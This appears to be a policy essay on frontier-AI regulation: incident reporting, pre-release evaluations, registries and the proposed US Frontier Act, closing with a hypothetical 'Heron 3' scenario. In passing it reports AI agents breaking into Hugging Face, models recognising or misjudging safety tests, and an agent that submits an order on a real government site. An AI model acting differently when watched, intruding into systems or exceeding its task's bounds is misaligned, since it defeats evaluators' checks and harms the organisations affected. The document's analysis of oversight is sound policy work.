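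Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, urged legislators to combine early checks with reports of adverse events. Ho and two colleagues had argued that testing before release cannot find every risk. Cheng and McKernon expected that without good evaluations, the next most likely way to discover a catastrophic risk would be a near miss or a catastrophe.

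Incident reports are not strictly necessary for evaluations, because an evaluator can run a first test without them and can learn about new dangers from published research or the press. But the reports are hard to replace over time, because they are the only one of the tools that can improve the test itself. To do that, they have to reach the people who write the tests. The EU is well placed for this because its AI Office receives reports on the largest models and can also evaluate them. California's reports go to an emergency office that has no duty to run tests.

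### When evaluations have to come first

Some uses of a registry depend on evaluations. McKernon and colleagues want governments to classify registered models by capability and write rules for each class. One of their example thresholds also depends on evaluations, since it covers some smaller models that have proved able to make dangerous work easier. A developer can't know that its model has this ability until somebody tests for it, so for such models the evaluation has to come before the registration.

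In 2024 Cheng and McKernon described legislators as "bottlenecked by the lack of effective safety evaluations". They argued that risk assessments borrowed from other industries did not suit products as flexible as AI, and that regulators lacked the staff to develop better ones. Leading AI companies did nearly all the useful research, despite their conflict of interest. Cheng and McKernon named only METR and Apollo Research as prominent outside testers.

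Legislators have since required testing anyway. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations without naming a test, while China sets numerical pass marks for content. But neither sets a pass mark for dangerous abilities. European and American law still largely let developers decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

Such a mark is hard to set partly because models outgrow tests. In an early trial that Cheng and McKernon describe, METR gave 12 tasks to four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Claude. All four found a password in a file system, but none could trick a university student into revealing login details. One agent researched a different person with the same name. METR concluded that the agents were far from being able to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026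 would probably complete most of METR's old tasks, so the results would no longer help an official tell a dangerous agent from a very dangerous one.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. Evaluators want to predict its behaviour in ordinary use, so their results will mislead them if it behaves differently during tests. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. A related problem appeared in Anthropic's first three break-ins of 2026, in which Claude mistook real organisations for part of a simulation. A model can evidently be wrong about whether it is being tested, and its behaviour may depend on its conclusion.

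This makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety and reports from ordinary use more valuable as a check, though it doesn't show that models routinely hide dangerous abilities from evaluators. The 2024 judgement therefore still holds for pass marks, but no longer for the duty to test, which two of the three governments have imposed without waiting for reliable methods.

### The Frontier Act

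Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act on 23 July 2026. It came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that they had published in June and then split into 11 bills so that fewer committees would have to consider each one, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains. The Frontier Act combines transparency, incident reports and independent evaluation, with more duties for richer companies:

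| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report by the day of release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Also a published risk framework, an annual audit, registration and quarterly summaries of internal risks |
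| Very large frontier | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Also continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier, with a report at least every six months |

Because the bill counts spending as well as revenue, it covers some companies that are exempt from California's extra duties. A start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $60 million would be a large developer under the bill but not under SB 53.

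The bill's definition of an incident is also much broader than California's. Developers would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified. The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the Homeland Security Department, which could order a shutdown. But according to Broadband Breakfast, the Act excludes incidents in structured tests and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Act would probably have excluded the attack on both grounds.

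Like New York's register, the Frontier Act's register would list companies and not their models. The independent assessment wouldn't depend on the register, because a company's compute, revenue and spending trigger that duty. If a new Congress passed the same text on 1 July 2027, the incident channel would open by the end of that year and companies would have to register by July 2028. The assessments would come last, because the country needs time to find and license verifiers. They would be due up to a year after officials licensed the first verifier with room for a client, so perhaps in early 2029.

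Verifiers would have access to a company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would examine internal use as well as released models. They would have much better evidence than a New York official, who depends on public documents. An official would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This is a sensible way to deal with outdated tests, though a sudden advance could leave few verifiers in business. The bill would also require an annual study of the market for verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

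Verifiers would have the difficult task of judging whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk far enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, taking account of both its probability and its scale. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected loss is ten lives, compared with a tenth of a life if the chance is 1 in a million. No existing test can reliably distinguish between these two probabilities, so the verdict would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement.

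If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Provisional orders would last 45 days and final orders 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding.

The threshold rule is a serious weakness because officials could raise the limit of 10^26 operations but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, the bill would cover fewer of the models that are as capable as today's most dangerous ones. Verifiers might also learn less from incident reports than they should. The bill restricts the reports to people with a specific need to know and gives Congress only anonymous, combined figures, so a verifier working for one company might never learn how another company's tests had failed.

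The main political dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the parent draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping limits on state law made it harmful on balance. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published a revised summary on 19 November under which stricter state laws would survive. No full text had followed by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

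Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and said that a combined bill could reach the House floor in December. Instead, Trahan may go ahead without him. On 2 December, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the country still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers and seem keen to regulate AI, so a similar bill may well return, probably with the weaker limits on state law.

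### Heron 3 with one tool missing

Suppose a country has all three tools and requires an evaluation before release. In January 2028 Northgate registers its plan for Heron 3, which needs 2 × 10^26 operations. On 40,000 rented chips at 40 per cent of full speed, training takes about 145 days, from 1 February to 25 June. Northgate wants to release the model on 1 September. The evaluators prepare in spring and spend eight weeks testing in summer. They find that Heron 3 can guide a non-expert through a difficult step in making a pathogen, and Northgate strengthens its safeguards before release.

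Without the registry, Northgate could still give notice in a letter, and the evaluation would go ahead on the same dates. But officials would be slower to respond if a hospital reported in November that its booking assistant had sent patients' records to strangers. The assistant's maker would tell them that it runs on a Northgate model, but they would have no entry with the model's details or an emergency contact, so they would lose a few days finding the right people.

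Late notice would do more damage. If the evaluators first heard of Heron 3 from the announcement on 1 September, they would finish their eight weeks of testing on 27 October. Until then, anyone could use the model without the stronger safeguards. If Northgate had published the weights, people could keep using the original version whatever the evaluators found.

Losing chip and compute records would make no difference to Heron 3, which Northgate has declared, but officials could then miss a second model that Northgate trained in secret for its own use. Northgate's chips can perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in 2028, and Heron 3 accounts for only 2 × 10^26, which leaves enough for another model of the same size. Officials would need records from the chip registry and the cloud company to have a reason to ask how Northgate used the rest. Northgate might truthfully answer that some of it went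 on serving customers, so officials would have to check.

In October a Heron 3 agent can't complete an order through its usual supplier, so it submits the order on a real government purchasing site. An official cancels it and no one is harmed. The evaluators had tested the model only on imitation websites, so they could not have seen this behavior. If Northgate has to report the event, the evaluators can add a similar task to the test for Heron 4. If it doesn't, they will use the old test, and Heron 4 may pass with the same fault.

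In the final case, every record is kept but there is no reliable test. The evaluators receive Heron 3 in June, as planned, and test it with questions they wrote for weaker models. It answers nearly all of them, and some of its replies suggest it has recognised the test. Officials know who built the model, when and on which chips, but have no sound basis for deciding whether Northgate should release it.
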